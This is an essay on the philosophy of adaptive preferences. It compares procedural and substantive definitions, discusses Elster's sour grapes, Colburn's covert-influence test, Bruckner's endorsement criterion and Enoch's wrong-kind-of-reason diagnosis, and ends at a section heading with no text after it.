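# Procedural and Substantive Definitions of Adaptive Preferences

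## Two ways to say what is wrong with an adaptive preference

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person forms or changes in response to which options are available to her. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, coined the term in the early 1980s, and moral philosophers, feminist theorists and specialists in development policy have argued about it ever since. The philosopher David Enoch (2020) gives a simple example in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. A teenager wants above all to compose great music, but she learns that she has nowhere near the talent for it, though she could make a decent philosopher. She takes up philosophy and in time comes to prefer it even to the life in music she once wanted.

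Adapting has spared her a good deal of frustration, and Enoch thinks it is often a very good idea. Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher whose work on human capabilities did much to make the topic prominent, even recommends some adaptation. Her example, as Terlazzo (2014) recounts it in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, is a child who gives up his wish to fly like a bird. But the same process can reconcile a person to poverty or mistreatment. When people endorse unjust conditions because they have adapted to them, their endorsement is at best doubtful support for those conditions. Terlazzo gives equal weight to the opposite danger, that anyone who wrongly dismisses a preference as adaptive risks failing to treat the person who holds it as a moral agent.

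### A working definition

Enoch starts from the philosopher Donald Bruckner's description of an adaptive preference as one "regimented in response to an agent's set of feasible options", meaning that it has been brought into line with the options the person can in fact obtain. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, says explicitly that the person comes to favour an option because it is available and the alternative is not. One of his examples is a lesbian woman in the United Kingdom in 2012, two years before marriage equality. Because she cannot marry the person she loves, she comes to prefer staying unmarried to getting married.

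Calling a preference adaptive in this sense is not yet a criticism, and almost everybody has such preferences. Even the most privileged people face restricted options, as Pettigrew points out, and people often respond by valuing what they can get more than they otherwise would. If adaptation were enough to discredit a preference, we would have hardly any presumption against interfering with what anyone does. So we need a further test to separate the troubling cases from the harmless ones.

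The philosopher Dale Dorsey goes further. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), he regards adaptation as a red herring, because when an adaptive preference is a problem, some other moral consideration explains why. Even without accepting his view, one can accept that a definition of *defective* adaptive preference must name something besides adaptation.

### Preferences that only look adaptive

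Enoch sets aside three kinds of preference that seem to fit the working definition but do not: settling for second best, avoiding a bad consequence, and acting on a false belief.

Suppose that the teenager, before she gets the bad news, ranks composer first, philosopher second and lawyer third. Music then drops out of her feasible set, and she picks philosophy from what remains. She preferred philosophy to law from the start, so that preference has not adapted. Her preference for music over philosophy need not have changed either. She may still think that composing would have been better, in which case her ranking is the same and only the list of available careers is shorter. She has adapted only if her ranking has become philosopher, composer, lawyer, so that she would now turn down music even if she had the talent. Enoch suggests that people miss the difference because they report that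 she prefers philosophy without saying what she prefers it to. Her choice doesn't reveal which ranking she holds, since she takes philosophy over law under both, and the two differ only in where they place music, a career she cannot have.

A person may also reject an available option because of its consequences. If the teenager gives up on becoming a composer because she learns that it would ruin her personal relationships, she has responded to new information, and she would still rather compose, all else equal. Pettigrew applies the point to a gay man brought up in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. He might prefer a relationship with a woman and his place in the community to a relationship with a man and expulsion, without any change in his romantic preferences. His preference is adaptive only if he comes to prefer the relationship with a woman regardless of its effect on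 his standing in the community.

The remaining lookalike is a preference that rests on a false belief. Enoch's example is a low-paid Walmart employee who bases his political choices on the belief that he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college. The problem seems to be the belief. This case is harder to distinguish from an adaptive preference than the other two, though, because adaptation can itself produce a false belief. In the fable that gave Elster his standard example, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Being out of reach is no evidence of sourness, so Enoch still counts the fox's preference as adaptive.

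With these cases removed, a preference is adaptive when information about what is feasible has changed how a person ranks the *same* options without changing how desirable those options are, as raising the price of one would. Clear examples are then scarcer than the literature suggests. Enoch tests the definition on a case from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal philosopher, who discussed Mormon women entering polygamous marriages. A woman who becomes a man's third wife may hold false beliefs that have nothing to do with adaptation. She may prefer the marriage only to remaining single in the same community, in which case she is choosing the best of her bad options. She may stay because she would lose too much by leaving, which is reasonable even if others impose that loss unjustly. Her preference looks adaptive only if she ranks the marriage above a life in a more equal society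 that she cannot reach. An outsider will often be unable to tell which description is true. The difference matters because, if the marriage was the best option available to her, a state that forbids it takes that option away without improving the others.

### Procedural and substantive definitions

Philosophers who think that some genuinely adaptive preferences are defective mostly explain the defect in one of two ways. On a procedural definition, a preference is defective because of how the person came to have it or how she holds it, regardless of what it is a preference for. On a substantive definition, it is defective because it is inconsistent with basic flourishing.

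Procedural definitions rest on autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* sets out the usual sense of autonomy as self-government, which means acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Enoch separates two values called autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter when she has the final say on it, and nonalienation when it goes according to her own deep commitments. Someone who forces a weak-willed friend to keep her own resolution may bring the friend's life closer to her deep commitments and still violate her sovereignty. A person with an adaptive preference still decides for herself, so her sovereignty is intact. When the philosopher Natalie Stoljar writes of an "autonomy deficit" in such preferences, the worry is therefore about nonalienation: the preference, or a choice based on it, may be less than fully the person's own.

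Substantive definitions rest on an idea of what is good for people. To flourish is to live a good human life, and basic flourishing is the minimum level of such a life, including adequate food, health and safety from violence. Perfectionist philosophers hold that what is good for a person in this sense does not depend on her attitude towards it. Nussbaum develops her version in terms of capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something, whether or not a person uses them. A girl who could attend the village school has the capability to get an education even if she would rather not go, but a girl with no school within reach lacks it, however contented she is. On Nussbaum's view, governments owe their citizens these opportunities, and as Terlazzo explains, citizens remain free not to take them up.

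A procedural definition is appealing because it allows people to disagree about how to live. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, grants that it seems to offer a way to distinguish adaptive preferences from those that deserve public respect while still respecting moral pluralism, the variety of values that people live by. She argues that it fails to do this, because a lack of autonomy does not pick out the right preferences. A substantive definition deals more directly with people who have accepted deprivation, since whether they have enough to eat does not depend on whether they are content. But somebody has to decide what basic flourishing includes, and people whose own values conflict with that decision will have their preferences treated as suspect. This is the core of Terlazzo's complaint against Nussbaum.

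### Two meanings of "substantive"

The word "substantive" also has an established use in the theory of autonomy, and the two uses are easy to confuse. On a procedural theory of autonomy, a person is autonomous if she reflects, or is able to reflect, on her motives and values in the right way, whatever values she ends up with. A substantive theory adds a requirement about the values or attitudes themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong versions, on which nobody can autonomously prefer to be enslaved or subservient, from weak versions, on which an autonomous person must have attitudes such as self-respect.

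A wife might prefer to obey her husband in everything. A strong substantive theorist of autonomy concludes from the content of this preference that it is not really hers. Someone who holds a substantive definition of adaptive preference can accept that it is entirely hers and object that it is bad for her. She could answer these objections differently, because evidence of long and careful reflection bears on whether she is self-governing but does much less to show that obedience is good for her.

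It helps, then, to ask two questions about any definition. Is the defect a lack of autonomy or a loss of something good? And does the test concern how the preference arose and how the person now regards it, or what the preference is for?

| | Test of history | Test of content |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect: lack of autonomy** | Elster, Colburn, Enoch | Strong substantive theories of autonomy |
| **Defect: loss of good** | No pure case; Khader's later definition adds a condition on history to a test of content | Nussbaum |

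*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* supports most of these placings. It lists Elster and the philosopher Ben Colburn among those who think the fault is a lack of autonomy, and Nussbaum among those who think it is a failure to match objective values. Enoch belongs in the top left because he looks at what caused the preference, although the cause he cares about, injustice, is a moral one. Some writers call a test "procedural" only if it requires no moral judgement. Enoch's definition is procedural in the wider sense, because he judges the preference by where it came from and not by what is preferred.

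The two columns can give different results for the same case. Enoch imagines someone who wants something bad until other people use unjust means to change her preferences for the better. Her new preferences pass any test of content, yet it seems clear that they are less than fully hers. He takes this as a reason against testing *autonomy* by content. This is not an objection to Nussbaum, because she need not claim that a preference for good things is always a person's own.

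No pure definition falls in the bottom left cell, because the way a preference arose cannot by itself make its object bad for anyone. History can still serve as supporting evidence, or as an extra condition that narrows a test of content, and Khader uses it in this way. A mixed definition combines the rows by requiring both a defect in autonomy and an inconsistency with basic flourishing.

Another answer, that adaptive preferences are irrational, fits neither the procedural nor the substantive definition. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* traces the fault to an error in reasoning, in which a person changes the meaning of the reasons behind her preference because an option is unavailable. Enoch agrees that many adaptive preferences are irrational in one respect: the person revises her ranking because wanting something she cannot have is painful, not because she has learned anything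 new about it. He denies that this makes the preferences any less her own, so in his view irrationality cannot replace either definition.

### Three uses of a definition

Whether a definition is good depends partly on what people want to use it for. Pettigrew lists three uses. The first is measuring well-being. On some theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, and it is an open question whether satisfying an adaptive preference should count. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* also describes adaptation as a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness as a measure of well-being. The second use is combining the preferences of a group's members into a single decision, which requires deciding whether to include adaptive preferences. The third is deciding when interference is permitted, since people normally let others act on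 their own preferences unless the action is immoral.

The answers can differ, as in Pettigrew's example of the unmarried woman. Suppose that in 2012 an official had wanted to know whether the ban on same-sex marriage was harming her. Her preference for staying single would have been poor evidence that the ban was not harming her, because the ban had produced that preference. Counting it as a reason to keep the ban would have let the ban create support for itself. But once the law had changed, nobody would have been entitled to push her into marrying.

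Enoch's distinctions lead to a similar result. He asks whether satisfying a preference shaped by injustice adds less to a person's well-being. He reasons that if preferences are like itches, their history is irrelevant, because an itch gives a reason to scratch whatever caused it. He thinks the stronger point is that acting on such a preference lacks the value of being the author of one's own life. Sovereignty, a person's claim to the last word over her choices, is separate, and she can keep it over a choice that lacks this value. Pettigrew leaves open whether a criterion that works for interference would also work for well-being and group decisions. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, sorts existing accounts into well-being accounts, which philosophers develop for their own sake, and political accounts, which they design to help reduce oppression. She wants each to borrow from the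 other, but a definition that suits one of these purposes need not suit the others.

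## Preferences changed by a hidden cause, as in the fable of the fox

In Aesop's fable, a fox calls the grapes sour because he cannot reach them. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fox to raise a difficulty for utilitarians, who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. If a landowner fenced off the vine, a utilitarian who looked only at the fox's present wants would find no loss, because the fox does not want the grapes. But the reason he does not want them is that he is convinced he cannot have them, and Elster thought it hard to justify keeping them from him on the ground that he does not want them.

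Elster described the psychology in an essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), and a slightly different version became the chapter of *Sour Grapes* about the fox. The process starts when a person wants something outside her feasible set. Wanting many things that one cannot have is hard to live with, and a psychological drive relieves the strain by changing what she wants. Elster compares this to the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea of reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash. The drive works "behind my back", as Elster puts it, so she neither decides to change her preference nor notices what is changing it. She usually comes to think less of the option she cannot have, as the fox does. She also tends to overshoot and want even less than she could get.

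Elster says that adaptation *usually* takes the form of downgrading options that are out of reach. A person could also adapt by unconsciously coming to overrate what she has. His test depends more on the limited feasible set and the person's lack of awareness than on the direction of the change.

Several other processes have similar results. A man who fails to get a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a comforting mistake about the situation. He may, like the fox, change how he values the job and decide that it was never worth having. Or he may deliberately arrange his life to enjoy the leisure that his lesser job allows. The fable is a slightly awkward illustration of the second reaction because, as the philosopher Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, the fox makes a mistake about the grapes, when he might simply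 have stopped wanting them.

Learning can also change a preference without adaptation in Elster's sense. He discusses a farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city, moves, and then prefers city life. If the worker has learned what the city is like, sending him back to the country will not by itself restore his old preference. If he has only grown used to his surroundings, he will come to prefer the country again. Elster therefore treats reversibility as the sign of adaptation, although he admits exceptions such as addictions, which can be irreversible.

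### Character planning

The man who learns to enjoy his leisure is doing what Elster calls character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own wants, which Stoics and Buddhists recommended. The planner knows that he is frustrated and why, and sets out to want something else. He acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire, whereas a drive pushes the fox. Elster illustrates the difference with an imperfect marriage. A husband may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Either will make him less frustrated, but the second should leave him better off, because he gets more out of the marriage he has.

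Elster's reason for thinking that only the husband who dwells on defects has an autonomy problem comes from a dispute about freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had argued that freedom cannot be the ability to do whatever one wants, because a ruler could then make his subjects freer by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Elster agrees about conditioning, and he thinks the same of adaptation, since in both cases something other than the person has brought her wants into line with her options. But someone who has consciously trained herself to want only what she can get has done this herself. For Elster, being free means being free to do everything one *autonomously* wants to do, and a successful Stoic can meet that standard with few options.

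Elster qualifies the point in two ways. A person's second-order desires may themselves lack autonomy, as when someone is addicted to exercising will-power. He also writes in the preface to *Sour Grapes* that he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own characters.

The distinction matters for public decisions because people may be satisfied only because they have resigned themselves to what they have. Elster imagines that industrialisation raises people's incomes but also teaches them to want much more, so that they end up less satisfied than their grandparents were. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction across people must then prefer the pre-industrial society, while one who has only people's rankings gets no answer, since people in each society prefer their own. Elster finds both results unacceptable. He thinks people who stop adapting to poverty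 gain autonomy, and that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. His argument depends on a supposition about how people felt, and he concedes that some of their frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations instead of more ambitious wants.

### Colburn's repair

Elster's argument requires a clear distinction between the fox and the planner. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) finds three versions of this distinction in Elster's work and rejects them all.

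On one version of the distinction, the fox's change is purely causal, while the planner engineers hers. But the planner's change also has causes, unless she is exempt from the laws of nature. Another version contrasts an unconscious process with a conscious one. This would count too many desires as threats to autonomy, because people rarely set out to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks that this makes eating and sleeping a threat to autonomy. The third version contrasts drives with second-order desires. Colburn tests it on a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of this reluctance because it is disobedient. If her wish to be obedient gradually removes the reluctance, a second-order desire has shaped a lower one, and Elster would have to call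 the process character planning. Yet she may want to be obedient only because her society leaves an independent-minded woman so few options.

Colburn also finds Elster's reasoning circular. Elster admits that he cannot define autonomy and treats it as a "mere residual", whatever is left after removing the desires that bad mechanisms produce. He therefore cannot appeal to autonomy to explain why the fox's mechanism is bad.

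To break the circle, Colburn first defines autonomy positively, as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions. Under *endorsement*, a person judges her values to be worth pursuing, or would if she reflected. A gifted geneticist and pianist who devotes her life to cancer research may never have weighed science against music, but she could have told anyone who asked why she chose as she did. Under *independence*, her reflection must be free of factors that make it less truly her own. Nobody's values are free of every influence, so Colburn specifies one kind that counts, covert influence. A preference is covertly influenced when its explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who holds it, so that it would no longer be the explanation if she knew about it.

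Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience come out wanting some. Each of them will explain this by saying that ice cream is delicious, but an outsider who knows about the advertisements will say that they caused the desire. Ordinarily the two explanations agree. If Colburn says that he practises the harp because playing it well is valuable, other people will explain his practising in much the same way, and his own view of his reasons has some authority. When an influence is covert, the person's own account is not part of the true explanation, and for Colburn this is why she cannot be said to have decided for herself.

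### What "necessarily" adds

Many influences on our preferences are hidden from us only by accident. The geneticist may have forgotten a schoolteacher who first interested her in cells. If someone reminded her, the teacher would still explain her career as well as before, and she could happily mention him when asked about it. Such influences pass Colburn's test. Hunger also passes, because a person can know exactly what makes her hungry and remain hungry for that reason.

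The cinema case is different, though the technique need not stay secret. If the manager announced afterwards what he had done, some people might still want ice cream, but the explanation of their desire would have changed. Either they would want it for another reason that they now recognise, such as its taste, or they would reject the desire and feel it only as an unwelcome craving. The frames alone could explain a sincere preference only while the audience was unaware of them. The test therefore concerns the relation between a preference and its explanation, so a preference for something harmless can fail it, and a person can pass without ever having thought about her preference.

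Colburn applies the same reasoning to the fox, who explains his preference by saying that the grapes are sour. If he realised that he thought them sour only because he could not reach them, he could no longer give that explanation, so the true one has to stay hidden. Character planning, as Elster describes it, is never covert in this way, because the planner knows why she is changing and could say so. Colburn thinks character planning can even support her autonomy, provided she would endorse the character she is trying to acquire.

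### Bruckner's reply, and where the test goes wrong

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with covertly influenced preferences. He considers a person who learns that a single-frame advertisement caused her desire for ice cream and keeps the desire anyway. He suspects that Colburn's treatment of such cases relies on an ambiguity between causal reasons, which explain how a preference came about, and justificatory reasons, which count in its favour. The advertisement is only a causal reason for her desire, while the taste of the ice cream justifies it and did so before she found out about the advertisement. Bruckner adds that Colburn overlooks the difference between what first produced a preference and what now sustains it.

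His case suggests that the test is too broad. If the cinema-goer's desire is unobjectionable once she knows its cause, it is hard to see what was seriously wrong with it a minute earlier, when she would have defended it with the same reasons. Colburn could answer that her reasons did not affect her desire at that point, since she would have wanted the ice cream even if she had found no reason to. That does seem to be some loss to a person who cares about deciding for herself, but it is a small one, and the test does not distinguish it from the losses that make adaptation troubling.

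One amendment would count a covertly influenced preference as defective only if the person would repudiate it on learning its cause. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic to this. The amendment no longer counts the cinema-goer's preference as defective, but it also changes what makes a preference defective. The defect is now that the person would reject the preference, and the hidden cause merely explains why she has not done so yet. This is close to Bruckner's own view, on which what matters is whether the person would endorse the preference after reflecting on its content and origin.

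The test is also too narrow, because people can adapt knowingly. Bruckner reports a referee's remark that preferences may respond to the available options without any covert influence, and he suggests reading Colburn as describing only the defective subset. But some preferences outside that subset are also troubling. Pettigrew's unmarried woman might know why her preference changed. Her preference would then pass Colburn's test, but it would be no better as support for the marriage ban. Colburn himself describes a woman who is always hungry and consciously cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. He classes this as character planning, though he allows in a note that something may still be wrong with her situation.

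Even the fox fits Colburn's account less well than Colburn suggests. Part of Colburn's argument is that the process would no longer be unconscious if the fox knew of it, but the more important part relies on the fox's false belief that the grapes are sour, which he could not keep once he saw where it came from. Holton's other fox has no such belief and just stops wanting the grapes. He could admit, "I went off them when I found that I couldn't reach them", and still not want them. Many resigned people talk like this. Their preferences have adapted, and the explanation still holds when they are aware of it.

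A further difficulty is that injustice plays no part in Elster's test, and nobody wrongs the fox. Elster does discuss the subjects of ancient rulers who came to glorify them, but he explains their attitude by the relief it gave them and treats the deliberate manipulation of wants as a separate matter. It is also unclear whether the test covers a girl whose family has taught her from infancy to expect less than her brothers. She may never have wanted more, so there may have been no frustration for a drive to relieve. Later writers focus on such people. Walsh (2015), in *Feminism, Adaptive Preferences, and Social Contract Theory*, defines adaptive preferences as those formed "in unconscious response to oppression". She keeps Elster's requirement that the process be unconscious but makes oppression the cause, where Elster required only a limited set of options.

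### What an observer would have to know

To apply Elster's test, an observer needs to know what the person wanted before, what she wants now, and what process changed her wants. Elster concedes that direct evidence about the process is usually unavailable, so he looks for indirect signs. Someone who wants many things she cannot have is probably not adapting in general. And if she wants to do something, can do it, and knows she could refrain, a lack of alternatives has not shaped that want. These checks work well for people with many options, but they help little in the disputed case of a person with few options and modest wants, who may have adapted like the fox or trained herself to want less.

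Elster tentatively proposes a formal condition for such cases. A person's preferences are autonomous only if a change in her feasible set does not reverse any of her strict preferences. She may still become indifferent between options that she used to rank, or begin to rank options between which she was indifferent. In Elster's example, a free civilian ranks freedom first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second and being a guard there last. Once inside the camp, he comes to rank being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked being a guard below both, Elster would see this as a truly Stoic mastery of self.

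The prisoner fails the condition, but it is strict. Enoch's teenager has reversed her ranking of music and philosophy, so she fails it even if she brought the change about deliberately. The condition is also hard for an observer to apply, because it requires her rankings under two different feasible sets, including how she ranks options that are closed to her, which her choices cannot show. Asking her may not help, because the fox and the planner can give the same answer.

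Under Colburn's test, the observer must also work out whether the explanation of the person's preference would still hold if she knew it. Telling her may not settle this, because her preference may then have a different explanation, as the cinema case shows. If she keeps the preference, the observer learns how she regards it now, but not whether a covert influence was behind it before.

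## A student who gives up music and endorses the change

The teenager in Enoch's example wanted above all to compose, found out that she lacked the talent, and came to prefer philosophy. Suppose she is now a philosophy student and her ranking has reversed, so that she would stay in philosophy even if she could be given the talent. Enoch allows that she may have talked herself into this consciously or unconsciously. The conscious version is harder to fault. In that version, she says she lost interest in composing once she saw she would never be much good at it, and she is glad she did. Her preference has adapted, but without the unconscious cause that Elster objected to, and it passes Colburn's test because she can give the true explanation herself. If her preference is still defective, the defect must be one that can remain even when she knows about it.

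### Bruckner's criterion

In 2009, two years before his reply to Colburn, Bruckner defended preferences like hers. He argued that many adaptive preferences other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes were fully rational and worth pursuing. He assumes that our ordinary preferences give us reasons to act, although other reasons can outweigh them. Those preferences also depend a good deal on accidents of personal history. The philosopher Ann Levey, for example, loves meatloaf because she grew up eating her mother's, and dislikes high heels because her brothers ridiculed her early attempts to wear them. Bruckner does not count these as adaptive preferences in his sense, but he argues from such cases that we should presume adaptive preferences are rational too. If a taste shaped so much by her family can still give her a reason to act, it seems arbitrary to dismiss another taste because it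 was shaped partly by her options.

The presumption can fail, and for Bruckner whether it does depends on the person's own appraisal. An adaptive preference is rational if she would endorse it on reflection, even if she has never actually reflected on it, just as Colburn's geneticist need not have weighed science against music. Endorsing a preference is also different from wanting to have it. The student might want to prefer philosophy because it would please her parents, yet judge on reflection that the preference was a mistake. She would then have a second-order desire for the preference without endorsing it.

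The first version of the criterion left it unclear what she should reflect on. In his reply to Colburn, Bruckner says that if he revised it, he would be more explicit that she must consider both the content of the preference and the process by which she formed it. The content is a life of philosophy instead of composing, and she has to ask whether she thinks it is the better choice for her. The process is her discovery that she lacked talent and the change of heart that followed. Considering the process matters for a student who is happy enough with philosophy until she recalls how she came to it, and then feels that she has been fooling herself. She would endorse the content alone, but she would not endorse the preference once she also considered its origin.

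Bruckner admits he has not solved the problem of how careful the reflection must be. Not every kind of reflection is enough, since a person might reflect briefly and endorse circular preferences, ranking music above philosophy, philosophy above law, and law above music. But he thinks requiring full information about the alternatives would be far too demanding. The student will never know what it is like to be a great composer, and if she had to know this before she could endorse her choice, hardly anyone's preference for one career over another would be rational.

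A reviewer raised a different objection to Bruckner: a person's talents may help determine which desires are worthy of her, so someone who sets her aspirations very low to avoid frustration wastes her life, however much she approves of them. This objection doesn't apply to the student, because she has no great musical talent to waste. A gifted composer who is afraid of bad reviews, takes undemanding work and endorses the change is a harder case. Bruckner resists the objection, and anyone who shares his criterion must accept that the composer's preference can be rational.

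### Whether adapting is good for her

There is also evidence that people benefit from adjusting their aspirations. Bruckner draws on psychological research into personal goals and well-being, and Enoch refers to this evidence when he suggests that pursuing a second-best option as if it were the best can be very useful. The student may have a much better life if she comes to prefer philosophy even to the music career she would have had with more talent. He adds that someone who keeps aiming at what she cannot get seems clearly irrational.

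That evidence supports adapting in general better than it supports the student's particular change. Enoch mentions Peter Railton's discussion of patients with colostomies, whose bowels empty into a bag outside the body. Patients with permanent colostomies have greater well-being than they had expected and than patients with temporary ones, but they would still rather not have a colostomy. They have adjusted emotionally without changing their ranking, so on Enoch's definition they have no adaptive preference. The student might likewise be contented in philosophy while still thinking that composing would have been better. To show that she gained by reversing her ranking, one would have to compare her with a student who had grown just as used to philosophy without reversing hers.

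Even if the reversal did make her happier, her happiness would be an effect of having the new preference and would not show that philosophy is a better career than composing. Enoch's diagnosis of the irrationality in adaptive preferences starts from this distinction.

### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose someone offers a person a large sum to believe that the universe contains an even number of stars. The offer gives her a reason to acquire the belief, if she can, but it is not evidence that the belief is true. Enoch imagines similar offers for wanting saucers of mud and for fearing kittens. The money would not make mud desirable or kittens dangerous. He takes his terms from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A *state-given* reason concerns the benefits of being in a state of mind, and an *object-given* reason concerns the thing believed, wanted or feared. Some philosophers regard state-given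 reasons as reasons of the wrong kind because they do not bear on whether the belief is true or the thing desirable.

If the student had learned that philosophers make a living more easily than musicians, she would have had an object-given reason to change her ranking. Instead she learned that she could not become a great composer, which gave her no new information about which career is more desirable. Her ranking changed because she would be unhappy if she went on wanting music, and that is a state-given reason. Enoch concludes that her preference is irrational in one respect, much like the belief of someone who is paid to believe that the number of stars is even. He does not object that she failed to reason her way to it, because causes we are unaware of help shape many of our preferences, perhaps all, and he sees nothing irrational in that by itself.

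This diagnosis assumes that one career can be more desirable than another regardless of which she prefers. On some views, preferences make things desirable, so there was no independent fact that her old ranking got right and her new one could get wrong. Enoch thinks the contrast between the two kinds of reason is plausible enough to count against such views. He also replies that even if some preferences determine what is desirable, perhaps only the most basic ones do. A preference between careers probably depends on something more basic, such as a wish to make beautiful things, so it can be wrong by the person's own standards.

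Philosophers also disagree about whether state-given reasons are always of the wrong kind. Mark Schroeder has challenged the claim that they are, and Enoch does not try to settle the matter. He claims only that they are of the wrong kind in many typical cases, and he allows that if his opponents are right, the suspicion about some adaptive preferences may be mistaken.

The student's reasons for preferring philosophy may also change over time. Enoch notes that a preference may rationally change when someone's attention shifts among several desirable things. After two years of philosophy, the student may have come to notice how satisfying it is to find the flaw in an argument, which meant nothing to her at sixteen. Her preference began as a way to stop being disappointed, but it would now rest partly on the merits of philosophy. An observer who knew only how it began would miss this. Bruckner's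 criterion accounts for it because the student reflects on the preference as she holds it now.

Enoch thinks that little follows from the irrationality that remains. The preference may still be a good one to have. A designer of human psychology might have strong reasons to give people a tendency to adapt, since wanting the impossible is bad for creatures like us. The person may also not be to blame. Enoch thinks that the student may be open to criticism if she could easily have kept admitting that composing would have been better, but that someone who would find the admission unbearable may not be. He doubts that there is a single overall verdict that weighs the advantages of adapting against the lack of object-given reasons.

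Enoch also denies that this kind of irrationality makes a preference less autonomous. A preference that someone forms for state-given reasons may be no less her own than any other, and no less a part of her effort to shape her life, though many people find it plausible that a deep enough failure of reason undermines self-government. The person who takes the money and comes to believe that the stars are even in number has reasoned badly about the stars, but she did it to get something she wants. The student has likewise done something about her disappointment. Enoch says that the conclusion holds on nearly every account of autonomy he considers, with a possible exception for accounts that judge a preference by its content. It fits Colburn's account, for example, on which autonomy depends on whether the cause of the preference is hidden from the person, not on whether that cause is a good reason.

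### Changing one's mind about the reasons

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, Seena Eftekhari's article in *Utilitas*, traces the fault in adaptive preferences to an error in reasoning. It distinguishes judging an option in one respect, which Eftekhari calls a criterial judgement, from judging what to do overall. A dieter may find that a dessert is better in every respect than going without, and still decide against it because of her long-term plans and her view of herself as disciplined. An option's unavailability can properly affect the overall judgement in the same way. It need not settle the matter, because some people go on pursuing a hopeless aim when giving it up would betray their most cherished values. The mistake is to let unavailability change the criterial judgements.

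Eftekhari illustrates a version of this mistake with a buyer choosing between a car that uses less fuel and one with a more elegant interior. She cares more about fuel because she has a long commute. If she learns that she cannot have the efficient car, she may sensibly buy the elegant one, but she has no reason to decide that elegance matters more than fuel, since her commute has not changed. In the version that Eftekhari treats as typical, a person changes the content of a criterial judgement instead of its weight. The student might once have valued composing because it was creative and now insist that only working out an argument is truly creative. She would have had no reason to redefine the word if composing had still been open to her.

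This account gives Eftekhari a reply to Dorsey, who holds that adaptation never explains what is wrong with an adaptive preference. On this account, the unavailability of an option explains the error, although many people adapt without making it. Like Enoch's account, it treats unavailability as the wrong sort of reason for re-evaluating an option, but it also requires a mistake in the person's judgements about the options, which Enoch's does not. Suppose a student no longer wants to compose and would turn down the chance, yet thinks as highly of composing as ever. Because she has redefined nothing, it is hard to find an error on Eftekhari's account, while Enoch could still say that her wants have changed for a state-given reason.

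The philosopher Luc Bovens proposed another way to separate troubling from harmless changes, which Colburn reports in a note. Bovens distinguishes a type, such as careers in music, from a token, which is a particular instance, such as the career this student might have had. According to Bovens, a person with an adaptive preference changes her ranking of tokens without thinking about the desirability of types, whereas in a typical case of character planning she can adjust her reasons for the ranking. On this proposal, the student has an adaptive preference if she disparages only her own lost career and still admires the same career in others. She is closer to character planning if she has reconsidered what makes any career worthwhile. Colburn sets the proposal aside because he agrees with the philosopher David Zimmerman that its focus on content is misplaced and leads Bovens to ignore important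 variants of adaptive preference formation.

Bovens and Eftekhari seem to disagree about the student who has revised her reasons. Bovens treats the revision as a sign of character planning, while for Eftekhari it may be the error itself. The disagreement is smaller if we ask why she revised them. If she thought about what she values and found that she cares more about understanding than about expression, her reason for the new ranking would hold even if she could compose. If her only reason is that she cannot compose, Eftekhari's objection applies, however general her new opinions are.

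### What endorsement settles

A person can endorse a preference for either kind of reason, and Bruckner's criterion does not distinguish between them. The student may endorse hers because she thinks philosophy suits her better, or because she is relieved not to want music any more. Only the first reason answers Enoch's worry, since the second is just that the preference is useful. Bruckner would call the preference rational in both cases, which is too generous if "rational" means that it responds to the merits of the options. Enoch makes the related point that the student may prefer philosophy, and also prefer to have that preference, without the preference being any less adaptive.

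But the criterion works well for deciding how other people should treat her preference. It gives no grounds for criticising her for having adapted, as Elster's condition about reversed rankings would, but it still allows criticism of a student who discovers that she has been fooling herself. It is also easier to apply than a test of hidden causes. Friends who wonder whether she means it can remind her how she came to philosophy and ask what she thinks now, without needing a view about whether philosophy is better than music. Her answer is good evidence of whether she endorses the preference, even if nobody can reconstruct how it arose.

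*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defends a similar position on adaptive preferences in general. It criticises Elster, Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen for overlooking the case for adapting and for failing to distinguish between different psychological changes. It accepts that adaptive preferences can be autonomous and can carry weight for the people who hold them, but urges caution about their roles in political processes.

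Bruckner's criterion suits her case partly because nothing in her story gives reason to doubt the standards she uses when she reflects. She lost one career because she lacked a talent, nobody taught her to think she deserved less, and she judges her new life by much the same ideas of what is worthwhile as the people around her.

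## Women who endorse norms that harm them

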